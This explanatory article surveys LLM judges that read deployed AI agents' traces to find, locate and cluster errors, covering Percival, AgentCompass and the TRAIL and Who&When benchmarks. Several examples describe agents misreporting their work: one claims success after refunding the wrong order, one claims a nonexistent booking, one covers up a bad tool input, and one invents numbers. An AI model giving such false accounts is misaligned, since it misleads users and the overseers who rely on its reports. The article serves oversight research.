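# LLM judges with memory that debug deployed AI agents without hand-written evaluation suites

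## Agents, traces, evaluation suites and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output or behavior of another AI system. Some companies and research groups now apply them to AI agents already in daily use. The judge reads the log of each run, finds errors, groups related ones, rates how serious they are and stores notes for later runs. The purpose is to spare engineers the slow job of writing test cases and grading criteria by hand for every new agent.

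### Agents and their traces

An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as by searching a database, sending an email or moving money. A deployed agent is one that real users or business processes depend on. Most agents that companies had deployed by late 2025 were modest. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. About two thirds of the surveyed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and more than nine in ten served people rather than other software. One team's agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and another's helped software engineers sort through incidents.

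Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer with two recent orders, one for a kettle and one for a lamp, asks for a refund on the kettle because it arrived cracked. The agent reads her message, confirms her identity and pulls up both orders. At step 4 it selects the lamp order by mistake. It looks up the refund policy, confirms that the lamp order qualifies, and issues the refund at step 7. It then updates the support ticket, sends a confirmation email and, at step 12, reports success to the customer.

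The log of such a run is a trace. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for software monitoring, and its *Traces* documentation describes a trace as a set of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or tool call. It has a name, a start and end time, attributes, an identifier for its trace and usually a pointer to a parent span. These pointers organize the spans into a tree, with the whole run at the top and the individual calls beneath it. In the refund run, step 7 would be one span, and its attributes might include the order number and the amount.

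Each span also has a status. The default, "unset", means that the operation finished without an error, while "error" marks something like a server failure. Every span in the refund run would stay unset, because the order lookup worked, the payment system accepted the refund and the email went out. The agent refunded the wrong order, and no status code covers that mistake, so a person or a program has to read the contents of the trace to find it.

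A trace may not record what went into and came out of the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still under development, define standard names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and recommend logging details such as token counts and why the model stopped generating. Recording the model's input and output messages, system instructions and tool definitions is opt-in. The messages are likely to contain personal data, and tool definitions can be large. A team that leaves all of this switched off could see how long each step took but have no way to tell from the trace which item a customer complained about.

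Even a complete trace differs from what happened in the world. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes the transcript of a run, or trace, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

### How experts build an evaluation suite

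An evaluation suite is a set of test cases and grading criteria that people write in advance to check an agent. In Anthropic's scheme, a test case has defined inputs and success criteria, and one or more graders score each attempt. A grader can be code, a model or a person. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a support agent that handles a refund. An LLM grader checks for empathy, a clear explanation and answers grounded in the refund policy. Code checks that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, that the amount was at most 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

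The kettle-and-lamp run would pass every grader on the list if the lamp was cheap and the agent was polite and brief, because no grader checks that the refunded order was the one the customer meant. Anthropic offers the entry only to illustrate grader types. Husain (2026), in *Hamel's Blog*, gives almost exactly the missing check, choosing the correct order, as an example for an order-cancellation agent. The check would take only a line to add, but thinking of it beforehand is harder.

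For this reason Hamel Husain, an engineer who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, and Shreya Shankar, who teaches a course on the subject with him, tell teams to start with traces instead of criteria. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes two passes. In the first, a domain expert reads traces and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, concentrating on the first failure in each trace because early errors cause later ones. For the refund run, the note would be about step 4 rather than step 7. In the second pass, the expert sorts the notes into a failure taxonomy, a list of named error types, and counts how often each occurs. The expert stops reading when new traces no longer change the list.

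Code can check for some of the errors on the list, such as a tool call with invalid arguments. For errors that take judgment to identify, the team builds an LLM judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) describes how. One expert, who has the final say on what is acceptable, marks each example as pass or fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. The critiques go into the judge's prompt as examples. The judge and the expert then grade the same cases, and the engineer rewrites the prompt until their grades agree often enough.

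Honeycomb is a software company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into data queries. Husain needed three rounds there to bring the judge above 90% agreement with the expert, Phillip Carter. Raw agreement is a fair measure in this case because about half of the examples were failures. Where failures are rare, a judge that passes everything will also agree with the expert most of the time, so Husain recommends measuring precision (how many of the flagged errors are real) and recall (how many of the real errors the judge flags). The exercise also changed the standard, because Carter noticed while reading the judge's critiques that he had been grading some edge cases inconsistently.

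### Why this is slow, and what it misses

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise reading at least 100 varied traces. A person should annotate the first 30 without suggestions from an AI assistant, because its guesses can bias the reader. Each failure type that needs an LLM judge then requires 100 to 200 expert labels. Between 10% and 20% of these labels may be used as examples in the judge's prompt, and the rest are split evenly between refining the judge and one final test. An agent with six such failure types would therefore need 600 to 1,200 labels, or fewer if the same trace can be used for several types. The team repeats the process when the model or the product changes materially.

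Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and two reported spending months collecting and labeling data. Another team's clients each had their own tools and local dialogue, so no common test set would fit them all. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checking and 52% used LLM judges. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review.

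That sample is small and a year old, but the interviews behind *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) gave similar results. Practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied on their own intuition, user feedback and experts.

A suite is also limited by the sample of traces it was built from. A failure that occurs in one run in a thousand has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 100 randomly chosen traces, yet an agent that handles 5,000 requests a day will produce about five such failures daily. Users also make requests that nobody tried during development. Anthropic notes that automated tests need upkeep as the product and model change, and that they can create false confidence when they do not match real use. The tests themselves can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected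 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive setup.

One remedy is to have a model write the suite. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge needs criteria, which somebody has to produce. They gave AI coding assistants the code and traces of 20 agents and asked for complete evaluations. The generated evaluation ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt in 17.5% of cases without special guidance, and in 65% when the assistants had packaged instructions, templates and current documentation. The unguided assistants repeatedly planned a careful rubric and then implemented it by counting keywords.

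Four months later, Husain tried an Anthropic tool for building evaluations on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. It found real problems with formatting and with handing callers over to staff, and he rated it the best he had seen at finding issues in a single pass. He still advised holding off on using it because he had to pick a failure to test before he had read the conversations.

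Both tools produce a suite that the team then has to run and maintain. The alternative is to have a judge read the deployed agent's traces directly.

### LLM judges and agentic judges

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the ordinary LLM judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item to grade, C is the accompanying context, such as a rubric or reference answers, and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. The judge's only information about the case comes from x, C and what the model learned in training. For the refund run, x would be the trace, and C might include a grading prompt and the shop's refund policy. If the trace includes the messages, this judge has a fair chance of catching the error, because it can compare the customer's complaint about a kettle with the lamp's order number.

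Other failures cannot be seen in the log. You et al. note that the log may omit the state of files, databases or live web pages, or that the verdict may depend on a fact that neither the context nor the model's training supplies, such as the current prescribing information for a drug.

An agentic judge can go and look. The survey calls this design "Agent-as-a-Judge" and writes it as a loop:

```
a_t ~ π(· | s_t)
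o_t = Ω(a_t)
s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)
ŷ = g(s_T)
```

The state s is the information the judge has so far, starting with the item and any initial context. A policy π chooses the next check, a, based on the state. Running the check (Ω) returns a finding, o, which the update rule u adds to the state, and the loop repeats. After the last check, at time T, the function g turns the accumulated state into a verdict.

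In the refund run, the first check might look up the order number from step 7 and find that the order contains a lamp. A second check might query the payment system to see whether the money has already been sent. The judge would then base its verdict on these two records as well as the agent's own account of what it did.

By this definition, at least one check must obtain evidence, verify a specific point or reassess a judgment based on another check's findings, so five copies of a model that each score the whole trace and then vote do not qualify. The definition allows a scripted policy and a preset stopping point, so a fixed sequence of tests can qualify. Additional checks do not guarantee better verdicts. When You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three shared benchmarks, the gains were uneven, although those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers and give little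 credit for seeking evidence.

A judge with memory can also draw on earlier traces. Episodic memory stores records of past cases, which the system retrieves when a similar case appears. The kettle run, with a note that step 4 was wrong, would be one record. Semantic memory stores general rules, such as a rule that the judge should compare the refunded item with the item in the complaint when a customer has several open orders. Some products use "semantic memory" to mean human feedback instead. Most agentic judges in the survey have neither kind of memory and keep only a short working buffer within a single evaluation.

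### What remains when the suite is gone

A judge without a hand-written suite still uses criteria, but more general ones. Such systems include a list of error types meant to fit any agent and a prompt with instructions for applying it, and they usually also take some human feedback. Percival, which Patronus AI launched in May 2025 and has since retired, is the clearest example of the whole design.

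The general list lets the judge catch errors that nobody at the shop foresaw. An entry such as "wrong input to a tool" covers the lamp refund even if whoever wrote it never thought about refunds. The list works less well for local rules. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds after 30 days, no general list will contain that rule, so the judge can apply it only if the agent's system instructions appear in the trace or a person supplies the rule.

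General categories can also be too coarse. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who repeatedly complain of "lag". A model may file these complaints under "performance issues", so the team doesn't learn that slow responses are a recurring problem. The usual fix is for someone who knows the product to correct the category, and the system can store the correction for the next trace. On hamel.dev, Husain doubts that people can leave the process altogether, because a judge has to align with something, usually a human. But he expects the human work to shrink as the evaluation system improves.

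## From a trace to a report: Percival and later products

Patronus AI, a San Francisco startup, launched Percival on May 14, 2025, as a tool for finding the step that made an agent fail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI debuts new Percival tool for fixing AI agent malfunctions* (2025). Percival's documentation is detailed enough to follow one trace from start to finish, but it gives few details about the models and methods behind each stage.

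### One trace through Percival

A developer first had to record the agent's runs, either with Patronus AI's own tracing code or by importing OpenTelemetry traces, and then open a trace and click "Analyze with Percival". Because a person chose which runs to examine, a shop whose agent handles thousands of refunds a day would need a separate way to decide which traces to open.

According to Patronus AI's *Percival Overview*, after the click Percival processed the spans and searched them for 20 types of error, from invented tool results to missing credentials. The closest type to the mistaken lamp refund is "tool output misinterpretation", which covers misreading or misapplying what a tool returned. To find this error, Percival would have had to connect the customer's complaint in one span with an order number in another.

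Percival then clustered the errors so that a developer could deal with a recurring fault once instead of reading a separate warning for each occurrence. The overview's example is a cluster of repeated tool calls, shown beside prompt text meant to prevent them. The overview does not explain the method Percival used to group errors.

Percival's suggested fixes were additions or changes to the agent's prompt. For the refund agent, a suitable fix might be an instruction to compare the item in the complaint with the item in the order before paying. Changing the prompt can't fix some other errors on Percival's list, such as a missing API key or a failed service.

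Percival also scored the trace from 1 to 5 on security, reliability and other dimensions. The refund run might score well on security, because the agent confirmed the customer's identity, but badly on reliability. The overview does not define the five levels, so a team would have had to learn from experience how a 3 differed from a 4.

Finally, Percival stored its findings in memory for use on later traces. Its episodic memory recorded which tools agents had called in earlier traces, and its semantic memory held feedback from people. Both terms usually have broader meanings. For the refund agent, episodic memory might have shown that the agent had always looked up the refund policy before paying, so a run that skipped this step would look suspicious. Semantic memory might have held a support manager's comment that the agent had confused two orders.

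Other accounts describe the memory differently. SiliconANGLE reported that episodic memory stored the errors Percival had detected. Patronus AI's *What is Percival* said the tool learned whenever customers confirmed an issue or marked one it had missed. These accounts may all be correct, since the documentation also mentions storing "generated insights". The differences matter because a history of tool calls helps a judge notice an unusual sequence, whereas a history of errors helps it recognize a recurring error but could also lead it to repeat an earlier misdiagnosis. None of the three accounts explains how Percival selected memories for a new trace, or what happened to a stored finding that turned out to be wrong.

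### What people still had to do

The developer applied the suggested prompt, then had to run the agent again to find out whether the fix worked. Patronus AI's *Concepts* describes this as a loop in which the team traces a version of the agent, analyzes the trace, updates the prompt and re-runs the agent.

Teams could also add their own error types, each with a description that Patronus AI likened to a judge's pass criteria. It recommended custom error types for medical, legal and financial applications, regulatory requirements and company policies. Breaking the shop's rule about managers approving late refunds would be a custom error type, so a team with many local rules still had to write many criteria by hand.

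A companion assistant, Percival Chat, helped users turn descriptions of success into evaluators. Its memory was separate from the debugger's. According to Patronus AI's *Percival Chat*, users could save details such as the structure of their logs or guidance on debugging, and the assistant would still have them in the next session.

The most concrete account of Percival in use is a customer story, Patronus AI's *Weaviate*. Weaviate, a database company, was building an agent that directed two others, one that answered questions about the data and one that modified it. The modifications ran in the background for several minutes, so the directing agent had to start a job, wait, and check on it before using the result. Percival found that the agent was confused about its task and suggested a clearer prompt, which the developer said "fixed it in one pass". It also found that the underlying model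 misunderstood how to use a helper function for one of its tools.

These diagnoses are plausible and useful, but a vendor picked them for a promotional page. The story does not include how many traces Percival analyzed, how many of its other findings were wrong, or what it missed.

### The case against checking single points

Patronus AI argued that LLM judges and curated test sets catch mistakes at specific points in a run but often miss flawed planning or misused tools. Early errors can cause later ones, so a check on the sixth step of a task may detect a failure without showing that it began at the third.

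*Where agent evals are going*, by Arize, which also sells evaluation software, explains the problem more precisely. In a typical LLM judge, an engineer writes a prompt template and connects each blank in it to a field in the logged data, such as the user's request or the final answer. The engineer thereby limits where the judge can find a failure before anyone has looked for one. If the agent passed an outdated value to a tool at step 14 and then covered up the problem, a judge that receives only the final answer cannot find it. The same judge would pass the refund run, whose final message reports success.

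The argument is sound against judges that engineers have set up this way, but weaker against LLM judges in general, because an engineer can also give a judge the complete trace. Patronus AI's own researchers did so in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight general-purpose models on complete traces that people had already checked for errors. The traces from software engineering tasks were too long for three of the models to take as input, and even the models that could read every trace missed most of the errors.

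Darshan Deshpande, the paper's first author, told VentureBeat that Percival differed from an LLM judge because it was an agent, able to track events throughout a run and relate them to one another. This would help with long traces. However, the documentation describes only the trace as evidence and mentions no step in which Percival queried a customer's database or payment system. If a trace recorded a refund that never reached the recipient's bank, Percival would probably have had no way to find out.

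### Claims about speed, and the missing test

Patronus AI told VentureBeat that early customers had cut the time spent analyzing an agent's workflow from about an hour to between 1 and 1.5 minutes. The documentation claimed savings of "hundreds of hours" for engineering teams. In TechIntelPro's *Patronus AI Launches Scalable Supervision for AI Agents* (2025), chief executive Anand Kannappan spoke of turning weeks of debugging into minutes.

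None of these claims came with a number of customers or traces, or with a description of how anyone measured the time. Software can probably read a long log faster than a person, but it matters more whether its report is right and how long an engineer needs to check it, because a wrong diagnosis can waste an afternoon even if it arrives in a minute.

Patronus AI does not appear to have published a controlled test of Percival or its memory. The product page carried the heading "Percival is State-of-the-Art", but the paper on TRAIL, the benchmark the company released alongside the product, reports results only for general-purpose models. The company's TRAIL leaderboard still had no entry for Percival in September 2026. TRAIL would have been a natural place to support the claim. The best general-purpose model scored only 11% when it had to name both the type and the location of each error, so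 a specialized tool had plenty of room to do better.

The company could have tested the memory fairly simply by running Percival on the same series of traces with its memory on and then off, and comparing both sets of findings with human labels. Without such a result, there is no way to tell whether the stored tool calls and feedback improved its reports, worsened them or had no effect.

### Retirement

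Patronus AI continued to offer Percival for at least a year. In December 2025 the company introduced Generative Simulators, which create practice tasks for agents in training and adapt them to how the agents behave. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI’s debuts Generative Simulators to support continuous evolution and improvement* (2025) still presented Percival as the tool for carrying out improvements. Patronus AI still listed Percival as a product in June 2026, the month it raised $50 million to build simulated worlds where agents can practice (The Next Web, *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*, 2026).

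By late November 2026, Patronus AI had replaced Percival's documentation with a retirement notice, *Percival*. The notice covers the company's whole evaluation platform as well as Percival, and gives no reason for the retirement. Patronus AI now describes itself as a research lab that develops training data and simulated environments. Outside researchers can no longer sign up for Percival to run the missing test.

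### What later products automate

The closest published design to Percival's is AgentCompass, from the company Future AGI. It finds errors in a trace, groups them by theme, scores the run on several dimensions and writes a summary with a priority for human attention (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025). At each stage, a model writes a plan, such as which spans to inspect for tool errors, and is then given that plan as instructions for the analysis. AgentCompass also groups errors from many traces into issues that engineers can track like ordinary software bugs.

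Arize released two related products in July 2026. One is a judge that takes scoring instructions in plain language and selects which parts of a trace to read. The other, Signal, runs continuously on production traffic, so nobody has to pick out a suspicious trace first. It groups recurring failures into ranked issues, with evidence and proposed fixes.

Datadog, a monitoring company that had invested in Patronus AI, offers a preview of Bits Evals. Hoover and Bevilacqua-Linn, in *Improve AI agent quality with Bits Evals*, describe a tool that classifies sessions by whether they met the user's need (yes, partial or no) and gives a one-sentence reason. It can use records of what users did in the application as well as the trace. A separate tool looks for root causes and, if it has access to the agent's source code, can propose changes to the code as well as to prompts. Bits Evals also drafts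 evaluators and test cases from the failures it finds. Engineers decide which failures matter, which examples to keep and whether a new version is ready to release.

Judgment Labs also uses written criteria, but has a model draft them. In *Create a judge*, a user describes a question in ordinary words, such as whether a lunch-ordering agent dropped a restaurant without telling anyone, and an assistant writes the rubric. The assistant can also recommend judges based on existing traces. The company advises users to limit each judge to one question and to state what counts as evidence. *Judgment Agent* describes a separate process that detects recurring issues nobody has thought to ask about, which the assistant can rank by impact.

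Datadog and Judgment Labs are therefore closer to automating the evaluation suite than to eliminating it. Their users get reusable checks based on real failures, but have to review and update them.

### What they remember between runs

AgentCompass has two memory stores. The episodic store holds findings about one trace, so that a user can come back later and ask more questions about that trace. The semantic store holds error patterns and good practices generalized from many traces. Before it analyzes a new trace, AgentCompass retrieves relevant entries from both stores and adds them to its prompts.

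Unlike Patronus AI, Future AGI published benchmark results. On TRAIL's web research traces, AgentCompass scored 0.657 for locating errors, against 0.546 for the best general-purpose model, and 0.239 against 0.183 for getting both location and type right. Its lead on the software engineering traces was negligible, at 0.051 against 0.050 for location and type together. Every AgentCompass run used the memory, and the systems it was compared with used different models and procedures, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much the memory contributed, if anything.

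Kartik and colleagues also argue that many of the system's apparent false alarms were real errors that human annotators had overlooked, but they do not report how many. In one of their examples, an agent printed 1,000 characters of a file when its limit was 500. The annotators recorded a failure to follow instructions, while AgentCompass classed it as a security risk involving data exposure. Its makers call the AgentCompass diagnosis more accurate, but that is debatable. Deshpande and colleagues had given their coding agent output limits partly to provoke errors, and its tasks came from public code repositories, so little was at risk if this trace came from that agent.

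*Agent Judge* (Gujjar and Li, May 2026) describes Judgment Labs' system of the same name, which can search similar runs, earlier labels and previous disagreements between judges while it works on a new trace. The system also compares its verdicts on past runs with human feedback and other signals, and uses the differences to revise the rubric for future traces. The lessons are therefore recorded in a document that people can read and edit. The company's assistant also keeps its own notes.

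Gujjar and Li tested Agent Judge on internal production traffic that human experts had labeled for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence did not support. With its first rubric, it was 76% accurate, compared with 74% for an ordinary LLM judge using GPT-5.4. After five rounds of revision, its accuracy rose to 86%. It then caught 88% of the traces with hallucinations, but 29% of the traces it flagged had none.

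Most of the improvement over the ordinary judge therefore came from revising the rubric rather than from the more elaborate search. Gujjar and Li do not report results for the ordinary judge with the revised rubric, which might have closed much of the gap. They also do not give the number of traces or say whether the revisions drew on the same labeled cases as the final test. If they did, the 86% is probably too high.

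Neither Arize nor Datadog describes a judge that keeps a memory between runs. Arize cites a 2024 experiment as a reason for caution. An agentic judge became less accurate after researchers gave it a memory of past judgments, and one early mistake carried over into every later decision that relied on it.

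## Finding where a run went wrong

Error localization means naming the step or span where an error occurred. The right fix often depends on that location. In the refund run, the agent picked the wrong order at step 4 and issued the refund at step 7. If a judge names step 7 as the error, an engineer might add a check to the payment tool, when changing how the agent selects orders would be a better fix.

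An agent's mistakes are hard to locate when they don't stop the run. A conventional program usually throws an exception where it fails. An agent can carry on, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

Traces can also be very long. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and the coding traces in the TRAIL benchmark average about 617,000 of them. The longest web research trace has 7.5 million. The models that Deshpande and colleagues tested on these traces in 2025 could take in at most about a million tokens. A judge can still fail on a trace that fits. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models become less accurate as their input grows and as the relevant passage moves toward the middle.

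Localization benchmarks differ in which errors a judge must find. TRAIL covers every error in a trace, whether or not it affected the result, while Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro, cover only the root cause of a failed run. In the refund trace, a TRAIL annotator might mark both step 4 and a formatting slip in the confirmation email, but the only correct answer on Who&When would be step 4.

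### How people labeled TRAIL

TRAIL contains 148 traces. In 117 of them, a web research agent answers questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. In the other 31, a coding agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from public code repositories. The research agent has a manager that delegates searches to a second agent, while the coding agent works alone.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging read the spans in order. For each error they recorded the span, one of 21 categories, the evidence, a description and a level of impact. They marked 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds. Labeling and checking took nearly two hours per trace, time that an accurate automatic judge could save.

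Reviewers checked 63 of the traces and changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between annotators. It is weaker evidence of agreement than independent labeling would be, because a reviewer who sees an existing label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. The annotators also did not check facts outside the trace, so they could miss a false statement that looked plausible.

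Many of the labeled errors in TRAIL are minor. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, and about 44% of the errors in their broader group had low impact. A judge that does well on TRAIL can find the errors that careful readers marked, but may still not identify which error made the run fail.

### How TRAIL scores a judge

Category F1 ignores location and measures whether the judge named the right types of error. For each category c, it combines precision and recall, then averages the results:

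```
F1_c = 2 · precision_c · recall_c / (precision_c + recall_c)
category F1 = Σ_c w_c · F1_c
```

The weights w_c add up to 1 and are larger for common categories, so a judge can score well while doing badly on rare but serious errors, such as failed logins.

Location accuracy ignores the category and compares the spans that the judge reported (P) with the spans that people marked (G). Deshpande and colleagues do not give a formula, and later papers define the metric in two ways. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe it as the share of reported spans that are right. Sanayei and colleagues describe it as the share of marked spans that the judge found:

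```
share of reported spans that are right = |P ∩ G| / |P|
share of marked spans found            = |P ∩ G| / |G|
```

Suppose people marked four spans in a trace and the judge reported only one of them. Its location accuracy would be 100% by Madvil and colleagues' definition and 25% by Sanayei and colleagues' definition. A judge that flagged every span would score poorly by the first definition and perfectly by the second.

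Joint accuracy applies the same calculation to pairs of span and category, so the judge has to get both right. Because the match must be exact, a judge that flags the neighboring span gets no credit, although an engineer who opened that span would probably find the problem. When an error recurs, the judge should report its first occurrence, except for excessive tool calls, where it should report the last.

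### Results on TRAIL

The best model in May 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores also served as the baseline for AgentCompass. On the GAIA traces, it often found a faulty span but gave the wrong reason, so its location accuracy was 54.6% but its joint accuracy was only 18.3%. It did better on some categories, with an F1 of 0.67 for misinterpreted tool output, the category closest to the lamp refund. Nearly every model scored zero on context handling failures, in which an agent loses track of important information.

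Accuracy fell as traces grew longer. Input length correlated moderately with location accuracy (−0.38), joint accuracy (−0.29) and category F1 (−0.30). Length may not be the only cause, since longer runs may also involve harder tasks. With more reasoning, OpenAI's o3 improved its location accuracy on the GAIA traces from 33.1% at low effort to 53.5% at high effort, but its joint accuracy peaked at 10.4% at medium effort.

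Newer models had mixed results when they read whole traces in one pass. Madvil and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Deepchecks, tested three of them in May 2026 alongside the company's own method:

| Judge | GAIA category F1 | GAIA location | GAIA joint | SWE-bench category F1 | SWE-bench location | SWE-bench joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.389 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.148 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
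| GPT-5.4 | 0.434 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 0.504 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.352 | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.410 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.238 | 25.9% | 8.7% | 0.330 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in Deepchecks' method | 0.547 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 0.698 | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The three newer models were much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing the types of error in a coding trace, but worse at locating them. They also had an easier test, because Madvil and colleagues left out traces that were too long for each model. For GPT-5.4, they excluded 6% of the GAIA traces and 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces.

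### Reading one span at a time

Deepchecks' method uses the same GPT-5.4 but has it grade each model call or tool call (a "span") separately, for example on whether the output follows the instructions and whether the reasoning is sound. The model can see neighboring spans if it needs them. Most grades run from 1 to 5, and a grade below a set threshold marks the span as faulty. Further checks cover the whole run, such as whether the agent kept to its plan or repeated tool calls without making progress. Another model then translates the findings into TRAIL's categories.

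Grading single spans and checking the whole run are both necessary. In one GAIA trace, an agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video but invented them instead. People had marked four errors in the trace. Grading single spans caught only the badly formatted tool call and the invented answer. Checking the whole run caught the invented answer, the poor search and the excessive tool calls, but missed the formatting error.

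A judge that flagged spans at random would score about 39% for location on GAIA and 19% on SWE-bench under Madvil and colleagues' definition, since roughly those shares of spans contain a marked error. The method scores far above both, but this definition does not count missed errors. The improvement over GPT-5.4 reading whole traces is smaller on category F1, which does count them, from 0.434 to 0.547 on GAIA and from 0.504 to 0.698 on SWE-bench. The separate translation step may also account for some of the gain in joint accuracy, because the whole-trace judges had to find and classify the errors in one pass.

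Sanayei and colleagues take a different approach with Sauron, an agentic judge built at the data company Scale AI. Sauron keeps the trace outside the model's context and searches it. A broad query might find the step where the refund agent looked up the customer's orders, and a narrower one could then retrieve the order number. The judge must cite a source location for every claim. A separate checker opens that location and rejects the claim if the text does not support it.

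Sanayei and colleagues turned each TRAIL category into a yes-or-no criterion and took Sauron's cited spans as its answer for where the error was. In October 2026 they reported that Sauron beat both TRAIL's standard judge and Gandalf, another agentic judge, on all three metrics. They also built 637 pairs of runs, planting a fault in one run of each pair. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf and an ordinary LLM judge did worse, even when given the full trace.

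### Who&When and the search for one decisive step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Logs in the hand-crafted part of the benchmark average 29 steps, and those in the other part average nine.

The benchmark paper tests three ways of reading a log. The simplest is to give the judge the whole log and ask which agent went wrong and at which step. This takes one call and lets the judge see how the run ended, but the judge has to find a single step in the whole log at once.

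Another way is to show the judge the log one step at a time and ask whether the latest step contains the decisive mistake. In the refund run, the judge would see the complaint and both orders by the time it reached step 4, with no later steps to distract it. A 12-step run can take up to 12 calls, and the judge rereads the earlier steps in each one. It also has to decide whether a mistake is decisive before seeing how the run ends.

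Binary search is the third option. The judge predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A twelve-step log takes about four calls, but after an early wrong choice, the search can no longer find the mistake.

Judges were best at identifying the agent at fault when they read the whole log, and best at identifying the exact step where the run went wrong when they read step by step. Binary search ranked between the two. None of the three methods was accurate enough to rely on. According to *DoVer* (2025), a judge that read the whole log named the right agent about 55% of the time, but found the right step in only 5.3% of long logs and 12.5% of short ones. Random guessing would have found the right step in 4.2% of long logs and 19.1% of short ones.

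Some of the judge's answers marked wrong may have been defensible. *DoVer* re-annotated cases and found that the correct step was sometimes uncertain. For instance, if an agent tries several strategies that all fail, more than one step could reasonably count as the decisive mistake.

The logs also leave out information that a developer would have. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for recording agents' outputs but omitting their inputs and context. Their benchmark includes both, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using the full traces. Scores on Who&When may therefore be lower than a judge would achieve on a well-recorded production run.

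Recent models are much better at the task, but on long logs they still miss the right step more than half the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five commercial models. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at naming the exact step on the short logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best on the long ones, at 39.3%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs but the right step in only 35.7%. Naming the agent doesn't help with a product that has only one, like the refund assistant.

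Judging from the percentages, the test had only 28 long logs, so small differences between these models mean little. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on steps by one log.

### Whether models already have the answer

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activations contain information about the faulty step that its answer leaves out. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read those activations, to identify the step. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen found the right step in 14.3% of the short logs with the best of three prompts, while a probe found it in 47.6%. They then altered the model while it was running, strengthening the link between the parts that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30.2%.

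But the probes had an advantage because Zheng and colleagues trained them on logs with known answers. A probe might learn where mistakes usually occur in these logs as well as how to recognize them. The seven models in this experiment were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain.

Training a judge on known failures can also work without access to a larger model's internals. *AgenTracer* produced training examples by planting faults in runs and by replaying failed runs with changes. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these examples beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

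### Who&When Pro and planted errors

*Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, avoids uncertain labels by creating failures whose cause is known. It starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. It then lets the run continue, keeps it only if it now fails, and labels the inserted error as the cause.

This method produced 12,326 failed runs, far more than people could have labeled by hand. According to *ReCast* (2026), the runs cover 26 source benchmarks, 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error, from misread images to poor coordination between agents. About half (6,257) are text only.

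Models now find the faulty step in nearly all of the benchmark's single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) therefore left those runs out of its October test and used 1,750 text runs with several agents. The high success rate seems encouraging for judges of single-agent products like the refund assistant, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

Some planted errors leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the step where the error was inserted. A judge could find that step by noticing the gap, without understanding what went wrong. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data left over from building the benchmark because that data revealed where the error was.

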